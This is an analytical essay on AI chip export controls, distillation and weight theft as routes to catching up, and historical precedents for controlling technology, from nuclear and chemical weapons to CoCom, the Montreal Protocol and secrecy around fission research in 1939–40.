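A developer with too few chips can use better algorithms. A new training method that halves the computation needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the developer's chips. Many such methods spread through published papers and through people who change jobs. Anthropic replies that developers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to improvements, so those with the most chips should also make the most discoveries. This is true for developers who discover a method, but those who read about it don't have to repeat all the failed experiments.

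Distillation goes further, because the follower trains on a stronger model's answers to many questions. That model's owner has already paid for most of the computation that made the answers good. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

In April 2026 the White House accused Beijing of "industrial-scale" theft of know-how from American AI laboratories, according to The Spectator's *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026). Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade restrictions on who may use American models, then collect the models' answers. The article also reports that OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice and that a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

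These are still allegations, made by companies that compete with the accused. An American developer can see when a group of accounts asks suspiciously systematic questions, but it is harder to prove who runs the accounts or how much the answers improved a rival's model. The law is also unsettled, and Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal.

Distillation probably cannot replace chips altogether. The follower still needs a stronger model to question and enough computing power to train on its answers. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argues that distillation can't make China's models match or surpass American ones but can bring them "within a few months" of the frontier. He therefore treats it as a way to partly evade the chip controls.

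A follower that stole a model's weights would avoid almost all the cost of training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, so chip controls would limit how widely it could use the model. Those controls would do much less to stop a small team of hackers, which may need to run only a few copies. Export licensing does little to prevent theft, because thieves take the weights without applying for a licence. Preventing theft depends on how well the developer, and anyone else who stores the weights, secures them.

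Finally, a developer can publish a model's weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the near-frontier model that alarmed US officials in July 2026. After that, chip controls could limit how many copies a Chinese company ran, but they could not stop people in other countries from downloading the model.

How much enforcement can achieve depends on why K3 succeeded. Better enforcement could widen the American lead if Moonshot relied on banned chips or on distillation, but it would achieve much less if Moonshot mainly found better algorithms. DePue's findings about Moonshot's latest models support the banned-chip explanation, but they do not show how much the chips contributed. Chips, distillation and better algorithms may all have played a part.

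### How far behind the followers are

Published measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier range from about four months to eight, partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind on an index of general ability that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, finds a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, a narrower measure but a more relevant one for anyone worried about hacking.

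Comparisons between countries give similar figures. Mint reports that researchers in both the United States and China put the American lead at roughly six months, and ChinaTalk estimated six to seven. Amodei's "few months" is less precise but consistent with these estimates. Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could extend the lead to 12–24 months.

None of these figures measures the effect of the chip controls alone, because followers would lag somewhat even without them. The figures may also understate the gap, because developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and because a model trained on another model's answers may do better on familiar tests than on new work. The lag of open-weight models matters most when assessing the threat from terrorists and criminals, but for a government worried about the Chinese military,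 an unreleased Chinese model may matter more than any model it can download and test.

### How long a control delays outsiders

A simple calculation shows how much time a higher price can buy. Suppose that a capability costs *C* today and that this cost falls *f*-fold each year. Outsiders can spend *B* today, and their budgets grow *g*-fold each year. They can afford the capability after *t* years, when *C*/*f*<sup>*t*</sup> = *B* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, which gives *t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / (ln *f* + ln *g*). A control that makes the capability *m* times as expensive replaces *C* with *mC*. The additional delay is therefore:

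delay in years = ln *m* / (ln *f* + ln *g*)

For example, suppose a capability costs $100 million, its cost falls by a factor of three each year, and a group's budget stays at $10 million. The group can afford the capability after 2.1 years. If a control raises today's cost to $1 billion, the group has to wait 4.2 years, a delay of 2.1 years.

| Yearly fall in cost (*f*) | Control doubles the cost | Control raises the cost tenfold | Tenfold, but budgets double each year |
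| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 6-fold | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.25 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |

The threefold rate is slightly slower than the fall Pilz and colleagues describe for image recognition, which works out at about 3.6-fold a year. The sixfold rate is within the five- to tenfold range that *The Price of Progress* gives for using a finished model. At the sixteenfold rate, costs would halve every three months. That is faster than either source found, but it could happen if AI greatly speeds up its own development.

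In the formula, the time gained grows with the logarithm of the cost increase, so stricter controls bring diminishing returns. A control that raises costs a hundredfold gains only twice as much time as one that raises them tenfold, but would probably require far more than twice the effort.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what the November rule could achieve. If smuggling and remote access supply 46% of China's computing power, ending both completely would leave China with 54% of it, as if each unit had become 1.85 times as expensive. That would set Chinese developers back by about seven months at the threefold rate, four at the sixfold rate and three at the sixteenfold rate. The longest of these delays would roughly double the American lead, from six months to a little over a year.

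The formula assumes that outsiders can buy as much computing power as they can pay for, but in a shortage some may not get enough at any price. It also treats *f* as the same for everyone, but a country with fewer chips may find fewer improvements of its own, or may work harder at efficiency because it has to. And it assumes that the control stays equally strong, though American policy since 2022 gives little reason to expect that. Finally, a control does not stop a buyer who can already pay the higher price.

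Above all, the formula leaves out distillation, theft and open release, which can suddenly make a capability almost free. The measured lag suggests that copying matters a great deal. China has about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. If American developers had only half of the world's total, they would have four times as much as China. The formula would then put China 15 months behind at the threefold rate and 9 months behind at the sixfold rate, but researchers estimate the real lag at about six months. Chinese companies may have used their chips unusually well, or concentrated them in fewer projects, but they also had American models to learn from.

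### The frontier and a fixed level of capability

A lasting shortage of chips can keep a country further behind in the race for the frontier, but it only delays the spread of any particular capability. Suppose that a control permanently makes computing power ten times as expensive for China and that the cost of developing a given capability falls sixfold a year. Chinese developers would be 1.3 years further behind than they would have been without the control, and this extra lag would last as long as the control held and budgets on both sides grew at the same rate. Every new American capability would still reach China, but 1.3 years later.

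This may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. Chips are a bottleneck for that purpose because training frontier models takes so many of them that the rival can be left short even if some get past the controls. The advantage lasts as long as the government maintains the controls and the rival cannot make enough chips of its own.

For a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from everyone else, the same control provides a single delay of 1.3 years. After that, the controls face the problem Toner described, because the capability needs fewer chips each year. A smuggler may be caught supplying 100,000 chips but probably not supplying eight. If the weights are already available for download, the government may not get even the 1.3-year delay.

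## Past coalitions that controlled materials and machines

American chip controls are only four years old, too new to judge. Other coalitions have spent decades controlling physical goods, including uranium, the ingredients of nerve gas, rocket parts, machine tools and gases that destroy the ozone layer. Their results range from near-complete success to almost no success.

### Why some weapons are easier to limit than others

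Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, yet countries have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of the difference to two features of the technology. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a drone that films weddings may look the same as one that spots targets for artillery. When military and civilian versions look alike, countries need closer inspection to catch cheating.

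The other feature is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or car industry, while one at a drone factory may learn about power systems that also go into many other products. The inspector could pass those details to a rival army or company. A country therefore risks more by admitting inspectors if it uses the technology widely.

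| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreement is easiest | Warships and aircraft: agreement is possible if countries rely on spying or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement is possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, which they split into 29 cases because some changed over time. Rockets are the most persuasive case, because their military and civilian uses became easier to tell apart while much else stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the Soviet missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s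 Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit their missiles.

By the 1980s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

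Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of their 29 cases as strong support for the theory. However, they coded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and some of the cases are weak tests. For example, they count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as a success for the theory, but anyone seems to have had little reason to want one.

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail, because military uses of AI will be hard to tell from civilian ones and AI will be everywhere. But their theory is about rivals who limit their own weapons and must check on each other. A supplier group has an easier task, since its members only have to agree not to sell, and they don't need the consent of the country they refuse. The theory also leaves out components and the means of production, which make up much of what supplier groups control.

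### Nuclear weapons

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens have the money and the scientists to build them, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* But Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he may have overestimated how many countries wanted a bomb.

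The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on inspectors from the IAEA, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe therefore class nuclear technology as one whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper that compares AI with older weapons, classes those uses as separable. The two judgements are compatible if they assume different observers. Satellite images cannot show what an enrichment plant is making, but an inspector inside can measure it. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs generally need about 90%. Centrifuges also scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

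Countries accepted these inspections partly because they had few other secrets to lose. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal civilian nuclear technology, but not that it would learn about their armed forces. They also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if inspections confirmed that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The inspectors at first concentrated on sites that governments declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they found that Iraq, a treaty member, had a secret weapons programme that may have been less than a year from its first test. The IAEA then also began looking for hidden sites, and by 2021 more than 130 countries had accepted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Even so, CSIS reports that the IAEA largely missed a Syrian nuclear site that Israel bombed in 2007.

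Inspectors can report cheating, but other countries have to punish it, through sanctions or force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025.

### Nuclear suppliers and the customers they lost

India's nuclear test in 1974 exposed a gap in these arrangements. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The following year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. They included France, which had not signed the treaty, and the Soviet Union. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

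AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel. The cartel had a large gap for its first decades because China did not join until 2004. Many Western officials believe China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s.

A private smuggling network also evaded the controls. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers, which Pakistan used to build its own enrichment plant. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It bought some parts from European companies and had a factory in Malaysia make others. The supplier group had written its rules for governments and large exporters, and some centrifuge parts look harmless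 when a dealer buys them separately.

Libya bought designs and large quantities of equipment from Khan, but had never enriched uranium on any scale when it gave up its programme in 2003. It had the money and the drawings but few people who could make the machines work, which fits Horowitz's point about organisation. North Korea, another of Khan's customers, had far more expertise of its own. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and later froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a deal with the United States. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

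North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty's inspections. Most later nuclear powers either never joined the treaty or left it, so the coalition's controls seem to have been hard for members to evade.

### Did the coalition cause the restraint?

Countries choose whether to join a treaty, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose that 20 countries in a world of 100 want nuclear weapons. If only the other 80 sign a treaty banning them, no member would ever build one, and the treaty would look fully effective even though it had changed nobody's behaviour.

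By 2016, thirteen statistical studies had tried to measure the treaty's effect, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu then estimated how likely each country was, in each year, to have ratified the treaty. They matched members with non-members that looked very similar, including in that likelihood. In the matched sample, members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

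This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty worked, but researchers can match countries only on what they can observe. Governments that want a bomb try to hide that, so two countries that look alike in the data may differ in the most important respect, whether they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably reduced proliferation, but the exact ratio is not very reliable.

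Sanctions, by contrast, look less effective than they are, because counting only the sanctions that governments impose misses the nuclear programmes that the threat of sanctions prevented. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way. But a government that depends on the United States for trade or protection can foresee the sanctions, so it never starts a programme. The countries that do start are mostly isolated and have little to lose, so sanctions fail against them.

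Nicholas Miller of Brown University supports this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new record of American sanctions. The timing also fits, as the United States began making military and economic support conditional on nuclear restraint in 1976. Miller reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards. South Korea and Taiwan held back under this pressure even though both had already started programmes, which suggests that the threat of losing this support could end a programme if the country relied on American protection.

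But the United States did not act alone. In *Roundtable XI-9*, a discussion of Miller's later book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was restricting the market at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which policy worked. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if the United States had let its allies have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have armed its own allies, and both would have lost influence over them. The two rivals therefore preferred to refuse everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their hopes for the United States and China on this precedent, but it depended on each side being able to restrain its own allies.

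Deterrence also requires the coalition to leave compliant countries alone. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has weakened its own threat by punishing countries that complied. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes in the 1990s, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow him. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, although the evidence showed that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement.

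This may help to explain a finding that Rising Powers Initiative describes, from a statistical study of how countries start and abandon nuclear programmes. The nonproliferation regime discourages countries from starting programmes, but it makes those that already have them less likely to give them up. A coalition that wants to prevent a capability therefore has its best chance before anyone has invested much in it.

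### Chemical weapons

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, having bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. One of them, thiodiglycol, is a single step from mustard gas but is also used in inks and dyes. A ban on such chemicals would have hurt ordinary manufacturers. Instead, in 1985 Australia brought together a group of countries to agree on which exports needed a licence. The Australia Group now has more than 40 members, but no treaty or inspectors. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, who agree not to make essentially the same sale without consulting it first.

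These rules make little difference to someone who buys within their own country. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through its own front companies and built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin. In 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had money, chemists and years to work, yet its sarin was impure and its method of spreading it was crude. The difficulty of making and spreading sarin probably saved more lives that day than any control on chemicals.

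The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, goes much further. It bans the weapons for everybody, including the countries that had the largest stocks, and sends inspectors to military sites and chemical factories. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this was possible because chemical weapons had only a small place in modern armies, while chemicals were everywhere in the economy. Inspections could expose few military secrets but many trade secrets, so companies pressed negotiators for limits that would protect them.

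The chemical industry also cooperated. Its associations advised the negotiators, and companies let inspectors practise in their factories. The resulting rules let a company cover equipment or restrict access, as long as it finds another way to show that it is complying. In 1997 the main association of American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, to protect both its reputation and its members' sales. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so if the United States had not joined, American companies would have lost customers to competitors in countries that had.

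The Chemical Weapons Convention required the great powers to give up little that their armies expected to use. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and countries with nuclear weapons had a more frightening deterrent. The convention therefore fits the pattern Emery-Xu and colleagues found, in which major powers give up a weapon when they have a substitute.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. That was 11 years after the final deadline the convention allowed, mainly because destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive. Still, inspectors watched eight countries destroy all the chemical weapons they had declared, and nobody has achieved anything similar with nuclear weapons.

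The weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention is that members can keep or make weapons without declaring them. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces used sarin again in April 2017, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectorate, so Syria had either hidden some or made more. They also dropped chlorine, which countries do not have to declare because they need it to purify water. Later in 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

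Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and Britain blamed the Russian state. A few grams are enough for an assassination, and inspectors cannot expect to find so little. The Chemical Weapons Convention has made it much harder to keep the stocks needed for a war, but it protects much less against a government that wants to kill a few people or has a permanent member of the Security Council on its side.

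### Missiles and drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime was also a response to exports. In 1987 Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States agreed to refuse almost all sales of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. They also agreed to license sales of many missile parts and materials. The regime now has 35 members, but like the Australia Group it has no treaty or inspectors.

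The Missile Technology Control Regime's clearest early success was against the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. The project relied on European companies for much of its technology, which the members' new controls and American pressure made harder to get. Egypt withdrew, and Argentina cancelled the project and joined the regime in 1993. Argentina was also short of money, and its elected government wanted better relations with Washington, so the controls were only part of the reason the project ended. They helped because they took effect while it still depended on foreign suppliers.

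In India, a control meant to slow military missiles mainly delayed satellites. India had used a stage from its civilian space rocket in the Agni, a military missile that it first tested in 1989. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia cancelled plans to give India the technology for an advanced rocket engine, though it still supplied finished engines. India did not put a satellite into orbit with its own version until January 2014. The engine burned extremely cold fuel, which crews cannot keep in a missile ready for launch. India's military missiles used other fuels and continued to improve.

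Countries that could not buy from the regime's members could also buy from North Korea. It had learned to copy Soviet Scud missiles and then built larger ones. Pakistan and Iran tested missiles based on these larger ones in 1998. North Korea needed the money, and it traded so little with members that they could put little pressure on it by threatening to cut off trade.

Drones spread much further. Large armed drones such as the American Reaper can carry more than 500 kilograms over long distances, so the regime treated them like missiles. When the United States refused to sell armed drones to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, both bought them from China, which is not a member. Turkey is a member, but its popular TB2 drone carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the strictest rule did not apply. Iran, also not a member, supplied attack drones to Russia for its war in Ukraine. In 2020 the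 United States relaxed its interpretation of the rule for slower drones, partly because the buyers it refused were turning to competitors.

The same regime, with the same members and methods, did better against ballistic missiles than against drones. Long-range missiles need special engines, materials and guidance that few companies could make in the 1980s, while small drones need motors, batteries and cameras that manufacturers produce by the million for hobbyists and phones. Vaynman and Volpe classify drones after about 2006 as widely used, with military ones hard to tell from civilian ones. Once commercial demand had created suppliers all over the world, no group of governments could have controlled drones without also controlling much of consumer electronics.

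### CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is a closer precedent for today's chip controls because it aimed to hold back a rival great power and its allies. The United States and its allies set it up in Paris in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and later applied it to China. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. It had no founding treaty, and for years members did not officially admit that it existed.

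Members agreed on three lists of goods, covering weapons, nuclear technology and dual-use industrial products. Each government then licensed its own exporters. If a country wanted to sell something on the strictest list, it asked the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. The veto stopped members from undercutting each other, but it also led to constant arguments. The United States wanted longer lists than the Europeans and Japanese, who traded more with the East.

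The United States had influence over European countries because they depended on American aid after the war and on American troops for their defence. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. This influence was not enough in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline by applying American law to them. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy had accepted limits on military technology, but they considered the pipeline a useful commercial project and backed their companies. Reagan lifted the ban within months.

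The most famous breach of CoCom's export rules began in 1983, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped the Soviet Union four huge milling machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The exporters described the machines as simpler models that the rules allowed. CoCom learned about the sale from an employee of a trading company involved in it, and the affair became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

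American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter and so harder to find. But the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived, and a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, may have warned Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Whatever the machines' effect, the embargo depended on exporters being honest in their paperwork, because CoCom had no inspectors to look in the crates and officials in Tokyo had little reason to doubt what a respected company told them.

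Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long CoCom delayed the Soviet Union. Western analysts in the 1980s often put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at five to ten years, depending on the product. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc began producing copies in the early 1970s. The embargo probably explains only part of this lag, because Soviet factories took orders from planners and had little reason to please customers. Soviet leaders also chose to copy Western designs, which kept their engineers a generation behind even when the copying succeeded.

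The embargo also cost its members money. In 1987 a panel of the American National Academies estimated that export controls of all kinds had cost the US economy about $9 billion in 1985. Some of the goods on the lists were by then so common that controlling them achieved little. Personal computers that had been strategic goods in the early 1980s were on sale in shops across Asia a few years later, and members removed many of them from the lists in 1990. CoCom lasted more than four decades partly because members kept revising its lists this way, focusing on the most advanced technology as older technology became impossible to control.

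CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales. Without a common enemy, governments would no longer let their allies decide what they could export.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Unlike these other controls, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 was meant to restrict its own members, who wanted to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals were cheap, safe to handle and common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica.

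The coalition that responded included the main producing countries from the start. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, made about a quarter. The industry had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 its American association accepted that international limits were necessary. DuPont was confident that it could develop substitutes, and it could hope to replace its lost CFC sales with them. But the substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless the limits also applied to all of DuPont's competitors.

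The protocol began with a plan to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes appeared, members tightened it to an almost complete ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. A ban in 1987 would have required governments to give up refrigeration chemicals that they could not yet replace. The weaker initial limit gave companies a reason to find replacements, which made a ban much easier to accept.

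The Montreal Protocol used both penalties and rewards to get countries to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that even modest trade penalties on non-members can help form a coalition. But China and India had growing refrigerator industries and large home markets, and they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from CFCs, and both countries joined within two years. Poorer countries also got ten more years to comply. Every country in the UN has since joined.

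CFCs were also unusually easy to detect. People smuggled some into the United States in the 1990s, when supplies were running out, but all CFCs tend to leak into the air eventually. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production.

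In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with wind models, to trace 40% to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. It took about six years to discover the cheating, but the scientists needed no permission to sample the air, and no company had to reveal a trade secret. Countries therefore didn't face the choice Vaynman and Volpe describe between catching cheats and protecting secrets.

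Members of the Montreal Protocol have ended about 99% of their use of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Many of the early substitutes warm the climate, so in 2016 members agreed to reduce those too. This coalition remains the most successful of those that controlled materials and machines, but it also had the easiest task, because no country gained power over another by having more CFCs, and a person with an old refrigerator could do very little harm with it.

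### The cases compared

The last four rows of the table apply the four meanings of success set out at the start. The entries for delay and harm are judgements.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Long-range missiles | Drones | CoCom goods | Ozone-destroying chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Weak: some ingredients, with many ordinary uses | Engines, guidance and special materials | Almost none for small drones | Advanced machine tools and electronics | Few producers |
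| Outside suppliers | China at first, and Khan's network | Companies in non-member countries | North Korea, and China at times | China and Iran | Neutral countries, smugglers and spies | Few, apart from illegal producers |
| Detectability | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | Good for large declared stocks, poor for small amounts | Good for tests, poor for parts | Poor | Poor once goods were delivered | Very good, from air samples |
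| Inducements | Civilian technology, alliances and the threat of sanctions | Access to the chemical trade | Better relations with the United States, and the threat of sanctions | Few | American aid and protection | Payments, extra time and trade limits on outsiders |
| Prevention | No | No | No | No | No | Not the aim: members gave up the chemicals themselves |
| Delay | Probably, by years | Unclear | Yes, for some programmes | Little | Probably, by an unknown amount | Not the aim |
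| Few holders | Yes, nine | Yes, for large stocks | Partly | No | Not the aim | Almost nobody still makes the main CFCs |
| Less harm | Probably | Yes, despite the attacks in Syria | Unclear | No clear sign | Disputed | Yes |

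## Past attempts to hold back knowledge, software and biology

Uranium and CFCs come from plants that inspectors can find, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. A scientific result or a computer program is much harder to hold back, because a single copy can reach everyone. Scientists, companies and governments have still tried several times, and some attempts worked for a while.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

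Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and soon tried to keep it quiet. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

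At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Whether this could start a chain reaction depended on how many new neutrons each split atom released. If each released two, at least half of the new neutrons would have to split another atom to keep the reaction going, but if each released three and a half, fewer than a third would have to. Only two groups, in New York and Paris, were then trying to find out how many were released.

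Szilard, by then in New York, wanted both groups to keep the answer secret. His colleague Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission did release neutrons.

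That same week German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friends, several of them refugees, quickly proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, as did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington.

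Joliot refused. He believed in open science and did not expect everyone to keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the New York group. His team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that four countries could keep their papers from Germany. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already published the same result, which made secrecy look pointless. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, also attributes the refusal to something an American had already published.

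On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each split atom released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany were urging their governments to look into uranium. Weart thinks Szilard came very close to succeeding. But the discovery of fission was already public, and any good laboratory could have counted the neutrons, so Joliot's silence might have gained only months.

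A year later, with Europe at war, American physicists did hold back their results. Szilard had asked a government committee to impose secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the scientists do it themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi had just found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, asked him too. German physicists later measured carbon, wrongly decided that it was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Some historians think the mistake mattered less than this suggests, because another German physicist spotted its likely cause and the army rejected very pure carbon partly because of its cost.

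In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without realising its importance. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated the others privately, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order.

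The science had changed little since 1939, but physicists were now more afraid of Germany. The plan was also easier to carry out because the committee needed only a few American editors to agree and did not depend on a laboratory in Paris. The secrecy lasted until the bombs fell on Japan in August 1945. By 1946 the American army itself wanted to release much of the research, according to APS News (2024).

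But readers could notice that papers were missing. TIME reported that *The Physical Review*, short of research it could print, had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. JF Ptak Science Books reports that Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, later said the lack of any American response to a discovery by Flerov and a colleague had helped convince the Soviets that such work was under way. The silence was only one clue, because Soviet spies had also been reporting on the British project since 1941. Readers could infer from the silence that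 a bomb might be possible, but not how to make one.

### Cryptography, from the 1970s to 2000

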